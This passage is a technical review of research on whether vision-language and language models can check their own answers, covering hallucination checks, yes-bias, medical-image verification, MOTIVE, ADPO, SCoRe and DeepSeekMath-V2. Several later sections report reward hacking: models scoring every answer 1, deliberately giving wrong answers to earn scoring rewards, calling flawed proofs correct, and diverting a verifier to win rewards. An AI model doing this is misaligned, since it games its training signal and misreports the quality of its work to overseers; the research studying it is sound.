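Checking the answer again can't correct an error caused by a detail missing from the image embeddings, such as a decimal point. The encoder usually processes the image without seeing the question, and the same image produces the same embeddings every time, so rewording the check doesn't help. The verifier can at best detect that the answer is implausible. To recover the detail, the program has to change the input, for example by cropping and enlarging part of the image so that the encoder uses more embeddings to represent it.

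Training on better descriptions doesn't solve this problem either. In *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small model from 2023, on image descriptions written by the stronger Qwen3-VL-8B. LLaVA became worse at identifying which objects were in a picture, and training on more descriptions made it worse still. Chen and colleagues suggest that the descriptions contained details LLaVA couldn't detect, so it learned to guess.

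Misreadings are easier to repair, because the information is still in the embeddings. *When to Rethink* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model had to find a percentage in an image of a financial table. It first answered 1.39%, from the wrong section of the table. After a self-check rejected this, it found the right section but the wrong year and answered 2.52%. After another rejection, it gave the correct answer, 3.14%. The image was the same each time. This is a single example, chosen to illustrate the paper's method.

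Even when the information is available, checking may be no easier than answering. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contrasts equations, which one can check by substituting the proposed solution, with questions about images. A proposed answer about an image is a hypothesis that comes without the evidence needed to test it. To check that a shadow on an X-ray is in the left lung, the verifier has to find the shadow, just as the generator did.

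### Checking a caption for invented objects

Vision-language models often describe objects that aren't in the picture, an error known as visual hallucination. Chen and colleagues found that a simple self-check removes some of these objects from the descriptions. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 described a wall clock that wasn't there, but answered "No" when asked "Is there a clock in the image?" The researchers attribute such errors to "language inertia", the model's tendency to continue a description with whatever usually comes next, and a specific question interrupts this tendency.

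In a test of the effect, LLaVA-1.5-7B described 500 photographs and was then asked about each object it had invented. Objects were deleted from the description when the model answered "No". The share of descriptions with at least one invented object fell from 49.0% to 36.0%, and the share of mentioned objects that were invented fell from 14.3% to 9.3%.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the model is better at verifying than at generating. But the second pair of figures implies that the model denied only 35% to 39% of the objects it had invented (depending on whether deleted objects still count as mentioned) and confirmed the rest.

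The same model does far better when someone else chooses the absent objects. POPE is a standard test with questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?", half of them about objects that are present. According to *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026), it has three versions of 3,000 questions each. The absent objects are random in the first version and common in other pictures in the second. In the third and hardest, they often appear alongside something in the picture, such as skis in a snowboarding scene. The table compares LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers on the first two versions, taken from *CAST* (2026), with the figure derived from Chen and colleagues.

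| Objects the model was asked about | How often it said they were there |
|---|---|
| Absent, chosen at random | 13% |
| Absent, but common in other pictures | 18% |
| Absent, but in its own description | 61–65% |
| Present | 89–91% |

The two studies use different pictures, and the objects a model invents probably resemble those in POPE's hardest version, which isn't in the table. Still, the gap is very large. Plausible errors are harder to reject, just as "London" is harder to reject than "Banana" as the capital of France, so a verifier's score on POPE is weak evidence of how well it will catch its own inventions.

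The experiment also doesn't measure false rejections, because Chen and colleagues already knew which objects were invented and asked only about those. A real self-check would have to cover every object. Of 100 mentioned objects, about 14 are invented, and the check would remove 5 or 6 of them. If it also rejected real objects as often as on POPE, it would remove 8 or 9 of the 86 real ones. That estimate is probably too high, since the model had already identified these objects in the image, but the published figures don't account for the real objects that the check would remove.

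### The tendency to answer "yes"

Many vision-language models answer "yes" too often, which leads them to accept wrong answers when a self-check asks whether an answer is correct. *VaPR* (2025) found that versions of LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL favoured "yes" on a test of paired images and questions, even where the right answer was "no". *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) notes that the bias appears in many kinds of yes/no tasks. Earlier work mostly attributed the bias to training data with too many "yes" answers, but this paper looks for a cause in how the language model distributes its attention.

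Not every model shows this bias. In *To See or To Please* (2026), Phi-3.5-Vision answered "yes" to only 39% to 43% of the POPE questions, although "yes" was the correct answer to half of them. The measured bias may also depend on how a program reads the answer. The program can search the generated text for "yes" or "no", or compare the probabilities of particular tokens, and several tokens can correspond to the same word. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* surveyed published results and could not verify which method was used for any of them.

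The wording of the check determines which kind of error the bias causes. Chen and colleagues also ask whether a sentence mentions objects that are not in the image. Here "yes" means rejection, so a bias toward "yes" makes the model reject good sentences. Asking the question both ways, as Davidson and colleagues did for invented facts, would partly cancel the bias.

Correcting the bias can make a "yes" more informative. *CAST* describes a method that steers the model's attention to the image. On the POPE version with common objects, the method reduced the number of absent objects that LLaVA-1.5-7B affirmed from 274 to 120 out of 1,500, but raised the number of present objects it denied from 140 to 223. With the correction, a "yes" multiplies the odds that the object is there by more than 10, compared with about 5 for the original model.

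### Wrong answers about medical images

Jin and colleagues tested self-verification on questions about medical images, using five sets of questions and six open models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered a question and then judged its answer in a fresh session. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers, and nearly half of all verdicts were wrong. Five models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on the medical questions than on tests of general subjects.

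The researchers also had each of the six models judge the wrong answers of all six, without saying which model had written them. For every model, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were higher when the answer was its own, by a factor of 2.3 to 8.5 after adjusting for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each generator's errors were. The second adjustment matters because, in the comparison by Lu and colleagues, a strong model's errors may have been harder for any verifier to catch.

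The most plausible explanation for this result is that the model misreads the image the same way twice. When the models answered again without seeing their wrong answers, they gave the same answer or a compatible one 79.0% of the time. Commitment to an earlier turn can't explain the result, because the verifier worked in a fresh session. The verifier may prefer its own style, but that seems less likely to matter for short answers.

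In another test, Jin and colleagues replaced each image with the most similar image from the same set of questions. The models still accepted 66.4% of the wrong answers they had accepted before, and 70.4% of the correct ones, though some correct answers may have been true of the new image too. On one set of questions, changing the image overturned most acceptances, at about the same rate for right and wrong answers. A verifier can therefore use the image and still fail to tell which answers are right.

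Jin and colleagues propose a check called MirageCheck, which reduces an answer to one small visual question. It applies only to answers that the model has accepted, and works in three steps:

1. The model answers the original question again without seeing its first answer. It then turns the difference between the two answers into a neutral question about the image. If one answer places a shadow in the left lung and the other in the right, the question might be which side the shadow is on.
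2. In a new session, the model sees the image and this question, but neither answer, and writes down what it observes.
3. The model receives the observation and both answers in random order, and chooses the answer that the observation supports. The program keeps the first answer only if the model chooses it.

The table compares MirageCheck with other checks. The acceptance rates for correct answers follow from the balanced accuracies and false acceptance rates that Jin and colleagues report, averaged over the five sets of questions. The last column shows how much an acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct.

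| Check | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain verdict | 84% | 73% | × 1.15 |
| Answering again and comparing | 95% | 90% | × 1.06 |
| Strengthening attention to the image | 74% | 64% | × 1.16 |
| Describing the image before seeing the answer | 74% | 59% | × 1.26 |
| MirageCheck | 62% | 40% | × 1.57 |

Strengthening attention to the image made the verifier stricter but hardly any better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Having the models answer again was the least informative check because they mostly gave the same answer. MirageCheck did best but is still weak. The models answered about 41% of the questions correctly. With a plain verdict, about 45% of the accepted answers would be correct, compared with about 52% with MirageCheck. MirageCheck also rejects 38% of the correct answers. It doesn't crop or enlarge the image,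 so it can't recover anything the encoder lost.

Plain verdicts are also a weak basis for revision. When each model revised its answers over five rounds using its own plain verdicts, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. With MirageCheck, it was 41.3%, so the better check prevented this decline but produced almost no net improvement.

All six models are small, and much larger ones may do better.

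### Choosing between answers to visual mathematics problems

Wu and colleagues tested whether models can choose the best of their own answers. They used six models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, all from the Qwen family or built on it. Five had been trained with reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning. The questions were 754 geometry problems from GeoQA and 1,000 problems from MathVista, which includes charts, diagrams and photographs.

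For each problem, a model produced four or eight answers. It then received all of them in a new prompt and had to choose the best. This prompt included the image in half of the runs and contained only the text in the other half. The table gives percentage accuracy with four answers. "Single" is the answer obtained by always taking the most probable next token, and the paper reports its accuracy only for GeoQA.

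| Model | GeoQA: single | Chosen with image | Chosen without | Vote | MathVista: chosen with image | Chosen without | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 13.8 | 16.3 | 15.6 | 16.0 | – | – | – |
| R1-VL-2B | 26.9 | 28.9 | 28.2 | 30.2 | 39.2 | 40.9 | 52.7 |
| R1-VL-7B | 39.7 | 44.6 | 43.9 | 44.2 | 59.3 | 63.8 | 65.2 |
| VLAA-Thinker-3B | 44.2 | 27.5 | 31.6 | 46.4 | 50.3 | 52.1 | 66.2 |
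| VLAA-Thinker-7B | 48.3 | 44.3 | 46.2 | 52.1 | 65.5 | 58.2 | 71.6 |
| VL-Rethinker-7B | 60.1 | 59.9 | 59.8 | 61.9 | 75.0 | 74.7 | 75.4 |

Majority voting scored higher than self-selection with the image in 19 of 21 comparisons, including the runs with eight answers. In the other two, it scored lower by less than half a point.

The most striking result is VLAA-Thinker-3B's fall from 44.2% to 27.5%. Choosing at random should not normally lower accuracy this much, since a random choice is as accurate as the average sample. Wu and colleagues explain that the two VLAA models tended to solve the problem again instead of choosing an answer, so the low score probably reflects a failure to follow the instruction more than poor judgment. With eight answers, the model's score dropped further, to 23.5%, while the vote's score rose to 48.3%.

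Across the 21 comparisons in Wu and colleagues' tables, selection was better with the image in ten, worse in ten and equal in one, and the average difference was about a tenth of a point. These results don't support the general claim in their introduction that the verifier performs better without the image. The effect varied by model and dataset. On GeoQA with four answers, the image made selection worse for both VLAA models but slightly better for the other four. On MathVista, VLAA-Thinker-7B chose much better with the image, while the two R1-VL models chose better without it.

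It is still surprising that the image made so little difference. One reason may be that the written solutions already describe what the model saw. If a solution says that an angle is 40 degrees, a verifier without the image can check the calculation that follows, but not whether the angle really is 40 degrees. It needs the image to catch such misreadings, and these models apparently made little use of it.

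### Visible self-correction

Models trained with reinforcement learning sometimes write that they have made a mistake and start again. Researchers call this an "aha moment". Wu and colleagues used another model to search the answers for such corrections and for written checks of intermediate results. They report that answers containing them were no more accurate than answers without them.

The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because the paper gives the accuracy of answers with an aha moment under the most favourable selection method, but not of answers without one. If the figures come from the GeoQA runs with four answers, as their size suggests, they can be compared with the same method's overall accuracy. On that basis, answers with an aha moment were 3 to 5 points more accurate for three models, about as accurate for VLAA-Thinker-7B, and 3 points less accurate for R1-VL-2B.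 Such comparisons can't show whether the corrections helped, because a model may correct itself more often on harder problems.

Wu and colleagues also counted how often, when the chosen answer was wrong, another sample was correct and contained an aha moment. This happened in 2.7% of cases for R1-VL-2B and 19.5% for VL-Rethinker-7B. They call these rates low, though the stronger model's rate is nearly one failure in five.

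The amount of checking a model writes out may be a poor guide to what it has learned from self-verification training. *SVSR* (2026) reports that a model trained to verify and correct itself could give more accurate answers even when it wrote out no checks.

### Several checking prompts instead of one

Zhu and colleagues examined how much the benefit of checking depends on the verifier and on the wording of the check. They first used separate judge models with 2 to 38 billion parameters to check the answers of Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 7B. If the judge rejected an answer, the Qwen model tried again. Checking improved accuracy, and larger judges generally improved it more.

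They then had Qwen2.5-VL-3B check itself with eight different prompts. Five were direct questions about the answer. With the other three, the model wrote and answered one, two or three checking questions before giving a verdict. The table shows final accuracy in per cent on everyday photographs (VQA), illustrated school science questions (ScienceQA) and images of tables (TableVQA).

| Check | VQA | ScienceQA | TableVQA |
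|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4 | 79.8 | 52.8 |
| Is the answer correct? | 47.2 | 81.7 | 55.0 |
| Does visible evidence support it? | 50.8 | 81.9 | 55.7 |
| Is the evidence it would require there? | 52.4 | 82.2 | 55.3 |
| Does it fit the question and the scene? | 52.1 | 81.9 | 57.0 |
| Does it contain an error? | 51.9 | 81.6 | 57.0 |
| One question of the model's own | 51.7 | 81.4 | 53.7 |
| Two questions | 50.6 | 80.9 | 52.1 |
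| Three questions | 50.2 | 80.6 | 51.4 |

No prompt was best on all three tests, although the differences on ScienceQA are too small to mean much. Accuracy fell on every test as the model wrote more questions, and on tables, writing two or three questions gave lower accuracy than not checking at all. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model's original uncertainty carries over into the questions it writes, and that these questions add chances for error. The same problem limits Chain-of-Verification.

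Their own method, MOTIVE, uses all five direct prompts. Each gives a probability that the answer is correct, and the score is the average:

s = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_K) / K, with K = 5.

If the score s is at least 0.5, the program accepts the answer. Otherwise the model tries again, giving at most three answers in total. Zhu and colleagues also train the model, rewarding correct final answers and penalising scores that don't match whether an answer was correct.

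The argument for averaging is statistical. Suppose that each prompt's estimate has an error with variance at most σ² and an average of zero, and that the covariance between any two errors is at most ρσ². The variance of the average is the sum of K variances and K(K − 1) covariances, divided by K², so

expected squared error ≤ σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/K).

With five prompts and unrelated errors (ρ = 0), the bound is 0.2σ². If ρ is 0.5, the bound is 0.6σ², and adding more prompts cannot bring it below 0.5σ². A high correlation is likely here because all five prompts use the same model and the same image embeddings, so a detail that the encoder lost is missing from every check. The bound also assumes that errors average zero, so it does not account for a general tendency to say "yes", which averaging would not reduce.

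The next table gives average percentages over five tests. The single self-check is adapted from the backward method of Weng and colleagues. A decision counts as right if the program accepts a correct answer or sends back a wrong one.

| Model | No check | Vote | Single self-check | MOTIVE | Right decisions, single self-check | Right decisions, MOTIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 55.1 | 55.9 | 57.5 | 63.1 | 68.9 | 77.5 |
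| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 60.5 | 61.2 | 63.6 | 68.6 | 72.3 | 79.7 |
| InternVL3-2B | 56.5 | 57.2 | 59.4 | 65.2 | 70.1 | 78.5 |

Unlike in the experiments of Wu and colleagues, self-checking beat voting even without special training. Here the models revised their answers instead of choosing from a list, and voting helped much less than it did on GeoQA.

Most of MOTIVE's gain doesn't seem to come from averaging over its five prompts. For InternVL3-2B, one randomly chosen prompt gave an average accuracy of 63.0%, compared with 65.2% for all five and 56.5% without a check. The contribution of training is harder to judge. In the experiment that removes parts of the method, the results for ordinary reinforcement learning match those for the untrained models to two decimal places on 15 combinations of model and test. Training is very unlikely to have changed none of these results, so these rows may not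 be a genuine comparison.

The number of attempts also looks odd. On ScienceQA, MOTIVE with Qwen2.5-VL-3B averaged 2.14 attempts, so it sent back at least 57% of its first answers. But if about 80% of first answers are correct and 86% of decisions are right, it should have sent back at most 34%. Zhu and colleagues may count attempts differently. By their count, MOTIVE needed 2.2 to 2.3 attempts on average, compared with about 2.5 for the single self-check.

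### Training one model to answer and to score

The strongest alternative in Zhu and colleagues' comparison was ADPO, which was about 3 points less accurate on average. Qiu, Jia and colleagues (2026) describe ADPO in *Unified Generation and Self-Verification for Vision-Language Models via Advantage Decoupled Preference Optimization*. It trains a model to end each response with a score between 0 and 1 for its own answer. The program samples several responses and returns the answer with the highest score. Because the score is part of the response, it is closer to stated confidence than to a separate self-check.

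Two simpler training schemes failed. In the first, the model earned a reward if its score was on the right side of a fixed threshold. Most answers were correct, so a high score nearly always earned the reward, and within 17 training steps the model gave almost every answer a score of 1. In the second, Qiu and colleagues summed the rewards for answering and scoring. The model then learned to give an obviously wrong answer with a very low score, which earned the full reward for scoring.

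ADPO avoids the first problem by rewarding the order of the scores. For each question, it pairs correct responses with wrong ones, and the reward is the share of pairs in which the correct response scores higher. This is in effect an AUROC within one question. ADPO avoids the second problem by using the reward for answering to adjust only how the model generates the answer, and the reward for scoring to adjust only how it generates the score.

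The table gives accuracy in per cent with four samples. The vote is over the same model's answers. MathVista and MMMU contain questions with images. In ReasonSeg, the model has to locate something in a picture, and in AndroidControl it has to give the next action in a phone app.

| Test | One answer | Vote | Highest own score | AUROC of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 62.4 | 63.3 | 64.8 | 0.522 |
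| MMMU | 47.7 | 50.7 | 50.8 | – |
| ReasonSeg | 71.7 | 71.7 | 72.9 | 0.672 |
| AndroidControl | 70.9 | 71.6 | 72.7 | 0.727 |

Choosing by score beat voting by only 0.1 to 1.5 points. With eight samples on MathVista, it reached 65.0%, compared with 64.0% for voting. Qiu and colleagues report a larger advantage of 2.1 points because they compare ADPO with voting by a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Their headline 34.1% improvement in AUROC is a relative increase, from 0.542 for the version that added the rewards together to 0.727 on AndroidControl.

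On MathVista, choosing answers by score helped, even though the scores' AUROC of 0.522 is hardly better than guessing. If Qiu and colleagues pooled the scores over all questions, the model may rank its answers to a single question better than the AUROC indicates. With eight samples, the method took 2.6 seconds per question, slightly longer than voting (2.1 seconds) but less than half as long as a separate judging step (5.6 seconds).

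Qiu and colleagues kept the vision part of the model fixed during training, so the encoder could not learn to keep more detail, and any improvement had to come from better use of the same embeddings. How well the trained model scores answers other than its own depends on the task. On AndroidControl, having it choose among eight actions proposed by the untrained model raised accuracy from 61.3% for a single action to 64.7%. On MathVista, having it choose among eight of the untrained model's answers gave 56.5% accuracy, lower than a single answer (57.9%) or a vote (60.1%).

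## Training a model to check its own answers

Most of the models discussed so far were not trained to judge their own answers, so their failures may be a poor guide to what training could achieve. ADPO and MOTIVE trained vision-language models to score or check answers, and the P(IK) experiments of 2022 trained language models to predict their own success. All three needed questions with known answers. A trained self-check still counts as self-verification because it uses no outside information when it runs, but its standard of correctness comes from whoever supplied the labels.

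### Building the task

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained small models on nothing but judging their own solutions to mathematics problems. (This Chen is not the lead author of the study of image descriptions in the previous section.) Each round of training has four steps:

1. The model writes eight solutions to each problem in a batch.
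2. A program compares each final answer with the known answer and labels the solution correct or wrong.
3. The program discards malformed solutions and any problem that the model got wrong all eight times. From the rest it picks solutions to many different problems, half of them correct and half wrong.
4. The model sees a problem with one of its solutions and judges whether the solution is correct. It earns a reward if the verdict matches the label.

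The model writes several verdicts on each solution, and training makes the better ones more likely. Each verdict's weight in the update is

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards.

If right verdicts earn a reward of 1, wrong ones earn 0, and six of the eight verdicts on a solution are right, each right verdict has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1.73. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that solution.

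The equal split in step 3 stops the model from earning rewards by always giving the same verdict. But it also trains the model to treat correct and incorrect answers as equally likely, so the model may reject too many answers when most of them are correct.

Discarding the problems that the model always gets wrong has a drawback too, because the verifier is then not trained on them. Chen and colleagues argue that such problems exceed the model's ability and provide little useful signal. The omission hardly matters for best-of-N selection, since there is no correct candidate to find. But it matters for a system that can decline to answer, because that system needs to reject wrong answers to these problems.

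### Does learning to check improve answering?

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters for 1,000 steps, either to solve problems or to judge their own solutions. The table gives average accuracy and length over six mathematics tests.

| Model | Accuracy, trained to answer | Accuracy, trained to check | Tokens, trained to answer | Tokens, trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
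| 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

Models trained only to check answers solved about as many problems on average as models trained to solve them, and their solutions were shorter. The 7B model trained to check scored higher than the one trained to solve on MATH-500 (74.7% against 70.9%) but lower on the 2025 AIME (11.7% against 18.1%).

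Neither kind of training improved the smallest model much, so training to answer is a weak baseline for it. Its majority-vote accuracy on MATH-500 was 52.2% before training, 54.2% after training to answer and 55.2% after training to check. The 7B model seems to have gained more. Both trained versions average 41% to 42% on five tests, while Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured an average of 35.3% for the untrained version on five similar tests. This comparison is rough because the two studies may have used different settings.

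The reverse effect was weaker. For the 1.5B model, learning to answer brought no matching improvement in judging its own solutions. Chen and colleagues also had all the models judge solutions by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model:

| Model | Right verdicts, untrained | Trained to answer | Trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
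| 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

The results for the 1.5B and 3B models fit the claim that learning to answer does not teach checking, but training the 7B model to answer improved its verdicts nearly as much as training it to check. Three small models can't show whether the asymmetry disappears with size, but the 7B result is a reason not to assume that it holds for large models.

Chen and colleagues argue that the model trained to check gives better answers because it can recognise errors while solving a problem, so it checks its work when something has gone wrong and skips the pointless checks that lengthen other models' solutions. To test this, they had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into partial solutions to 1,545 problems and asked the models to continue. The model trained to check recovered from the mistakes significantly more often than the other two. However, the inserted mistakes may have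 been easier to spot than the model's own.

Another explanation is that the model was partly learning to solve problems when it learned to check answers. Zhou and colleagues' case studies suggested that verifiers often work out the answer themselves and compare it with the one they were given. If a model does that, rewarding correct verdicts also rewards correct solutions, and the training resembles ordinary training on answers. The experiments don't separate the two explanations. Training on problems whose answers can be checked by substitution would help, because a model can reach the right verdict on them without solving the problem.

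Adding the trained verdicts to a majority vote on answers raised the 1.5B model's accuracy by 1.2 points on MATH-500 and 1.4 on a set of olympiad problems. On the 2025 AIME, accuracy rose from 3.3% to 6.7%, which is one more problem out of 30. Without the training, adding the model's verdicts mostly made no difference or lowered accuracy.

Alternating between training on answers and training on checking gave average scores of 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3% for the three model sizes. This beat training on answers alone at every size, though for the 3B model it was no better than training on checking alone. *FABSVer* (2026) describes the more common approach, which trains both tasks together and bases both rewards on known answers. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, mixing the tasks within each step worked less well than alternating, and the 7B model averaged 37.2%, lower than with ordinary training.

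### Checks inside the chain of thought

Reasoning models check their work without a separate prompt, and Kang and colleagues measured how often this changes the answer. They collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five mathematics tests. Another model marked each candidate answer in the reasoning. The researchers treated the text between one candidate and the next as a reflection and compared both candidates with the correct answer.

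Over 90% of the reflections only confirmed the previous answer, and usually fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. Text after the first candidate answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

The 90% figure makes the checks look worse than they are, because most first answers were correct and the model was right to confirm them. The share of wrong first answers that the model corrects is more informative, and another of Kang and colleagues' experiments allows an estimate for Qwen3-8B. Accuracy was 80.9% when the model was stopped at its first candidate answer and 84.7% when it was allowed to finish. Continuing therefore recovered about a fifth of the accuracy lost to wrong first answers (3.8 of 19.1 percentage points), after subtracting any correct answers the model changed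 to wrong ones. The 90% figure also leaves out mistakes that a model catches before it reaches a first answer.

*REIN* (2026) trains a model to reflect on a draft answer and to abstain when the draft is unreliable. Reflection corrected 82 of 747 wrong drafts (11.0%) and spoiled 22 of 2,454 correct ones (0.9%). The correction rate was about 12 times the spoiling rate. It needed to be only 3.3 times as high to break even, because there were 3.3 correct drafts for every wrong one. The net gain was only 60 answers in 3,201, or 1.9 percentage points, because reflection left most wrong drafts uncorrected.

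Later checks in the same chain of thought may be worse than early ones. *FoE* (2026) reports that when reasoning models continue to further solutions, they reflect less often, abandon more of their reflections, and find more superficial errors. Corrections that fix nothing become more common than real ones.

Kang and colleagues also tested whether training can make these checks more effective. They fine-tuned two small models on solutions cut off after one to six candidate answers, keeping the total amount of text equal. Training on solutions with six candidates gave accuracy 4.05 points higher than training on solutions with one, but 3.75 points of this came from better first answers and only 0.3 from later corrections. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on two other models, raising first-answer accuracy by 7.7 and 4.6 points and the gain from later corrections by 0.1 and 0.3 points.

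Training the models on more examples of successful correction didn't help either. Kang and colleagues varied the share of training solutions, from 0% to 100%, in which a wrong answer was followed by a right one. The chance that the next candidate was right after a wrong one stayed between 5% and 6% for Llama-3.1-8B and around 4% for Qwen2.5-7B, which suggests that imitating corrections doesn't teach a model when to make them.

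### Rewarding a better second attempt

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind had met the same obstacle a year earlier in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to improve its answers to competition mathematics problems when told that there "might be an error" in its first attempt. Their method, SCoRe, bases its rewards on known answers, or on test suites for coding tasks, but neither is available to the trained model when it is in use.

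The table compares SCoRe with two kinds of fine-tuning on examples. The last two columns show the recovery and harm rates from the previous sections, calculated from the published figures.

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong answers repaired | Correct answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| Successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
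| Wrong answers paired with correct ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| The same, plus correct answers left alone | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

A model trained only on successful corrections changed its answers too readily. Adding examples of unchanged correct answers to the paired data made the model stop changing its answers altogether. Kumar and colleagues call this second failure behaviour collapse. Reinforcement learning can cause the same failure, because giving the best possible first answer and then repeating it earns as much reward in training as real correction does.

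A model fine-tuned on a fixed set of mistakes got better at correcting those mistakes but worse at correcting the ones it made after training. SCoRe therefore trains the model on new attempts it generates as training proceeds.

It does so in two stages. The first rewards only the second attempt and keeps the first close to what the untrained model would write, so that the two don't become copies. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second:

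bonus = α · (reward of second attempt − reward of first attempt).

Repairing a wrong answer earns an extra α, spoiling a correct one costs α, and repeating an answer earns nothing extra.

Before SCoRe training, the model's accuracy fell 11.2 points from its first attempt to its second. After training, it rose 4.4 points. Of this 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones, and only 1.2 came from correcting more wrong answers. Training the model only on its first attempt reached 61.8% accuracy. The full procedure scored 2.6 points higher, a difference of 13 problems out of 500.

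SCoRe was more accurate when combined with voting. Voting on 32 solutions per problem raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while voting on 16 solutions and their revisions raised it by 10.5. Prompted revision had usually been less accurate than voting.

### Proofs without a final answer to compare

A program can label a numerical answer by comparing it with the known one, but it can't label a proof this way. A correct final number can also come from faulty reasoning, so a verifier trained on such labels may not learn to find flaws. For *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) instead had mathematicians score model-written proofs of contest problems, giving 1 for complete and rigorous proofs, 0.5 for those with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for those with fatal flaws. The researchers then trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and predict its score.

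A verifier could still earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score but inventing its faults. Shao and colleagues therefore had the mathematicians grade the verifier's reports as well, and trained a "meta-verifier" to judge whether the reported faults were real. Adding its judgment to the reward raised the average quality of the reports from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the proof scores less accurate. The meta-verifier was also used to measure this improvement, so the figures may overstate it.

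The verifier's scores then served as rewards for training a proof generator. When asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response, the generator tended to call its proof correct even where the verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues responded by rewarding honest assessment:

reward = 0.76 · (proof score) + 0.24 · (accuracy of the self-assigned score) · (quality of the self-assessment).

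The generator earns 0.24 for a worthless proof that it describes as worthless, nothing for the same proof presented as correct, and 1 for a correct proof with a sound assessment.

As the proofs improved, their flaws became harder for people to find, and in the last two rounds of training the models produced all the labels. The verifier examined each proof many times, and the meta-verifier reviewed every report of a fault. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough reports of the lowest score, the proof got that score. If it confirmed no reports of any fault, the proof counted as correct. Shao and colleagues say that the labels agreed well with expert judgment in spot checks. But if the verifier misses a proof's flaws on every attempt, the proof enters the training data as correct, and further training reinforces the verifier's tendency to miss such flaws.

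In use, one final model both writes and checks the proofs, so this is self-verification in the full sense. For the hardest problems, it wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds or until one passed all 64 checks. Experts judged that the model solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. The proofs for every fully solved problem had passed all 64 checks, and on the other problems the model usually identified real faults in its own proofs.

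These grades are much stronger evidence than the experiments on repeated revision, where the project's own verifier did the scoring. They show that a trained model can be reliable when it accepts an answer to a very hard problem, at least after thousands of checks. But Shao and colleagues did not run a version without checking on the same amount of computation, so the grades don't show how much of the success came from checking.

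*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) replaces the human graders with reference solutions. A model that can't find the gap in an attempt on its own can often find it when shown the correct solution. The method trains the verifier to give the same feedback without seeing the solution. Much as with SCoRe, training on the verifier's own text worked, but imitating written examples of the feedback failed.

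### When the model supplies its own reward

All these methods depend at some point on known answers, test suites or expert grades. Chen and colleagues leave open whether their results extend beyond mathematics. Essays and medical advice usually have no answer key, and the obvious substitute is to use a model's verdicts as the reward.

The generator can learn to satisfy the verifier without becoming more accurate. The average reward is the share of answers that the verifier accepts. For the example verifier, which accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, the average reward is 0.48 when the generator is right 30% of the time. Making every answer correct would raise it to 0.9, but so would finding a style of wrong answer that the verifier accepts 90% of the time. When one model plays both roles, it can also raise the reward by judging its answers more leniently.

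*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) turns each request into a checklist and rewards the share of items that a response satisfies, which extends the method to tasks without a single correct answer. Here too, the model became too lenient when it judged its own responses during training, and the rewards inflated unless the researchers added a mechanism to keep the judging stable. In *Mind the Gap*, filtering also stopped helping within a few rounds of training on self-accepted answers.

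A generator can learn to exploit even a separate verifier. *ScalePRM* (2025) trained a verifier without known answers and used it to reward a generator, which then did better on competition mathematics than a generator rewarded with known answers. In other runs, the generator learned to divert the verifier from the actual problem and earned perfect rewards with almost no correct answers. When the reward depended on the share of correct steps, some generators split trivial operations into many steps, and others put the whole solution into a single step.

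Joint training can also reward a model for writing obviously wrong answers, because they are easy to judge, a loophole described in the ADPO paper. *V₁* (2026) trains a language model to solve problems and compare its own solutions. To prevent this loophole, it trains on a pair only if at least one solution is correct, which again requires known answers. With this rule, joint training also improved accuracy on single attempts.

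A better verifier reduces exploitation but doesn't eliminate it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions, using rewards from a verifier that agreed with the majority of a reference panel 92% of the time. Throughout training, the panel rejected 15% to 21% of the items the verifier newly credited on the medical questions and 19% to 28% on the scientific ones.
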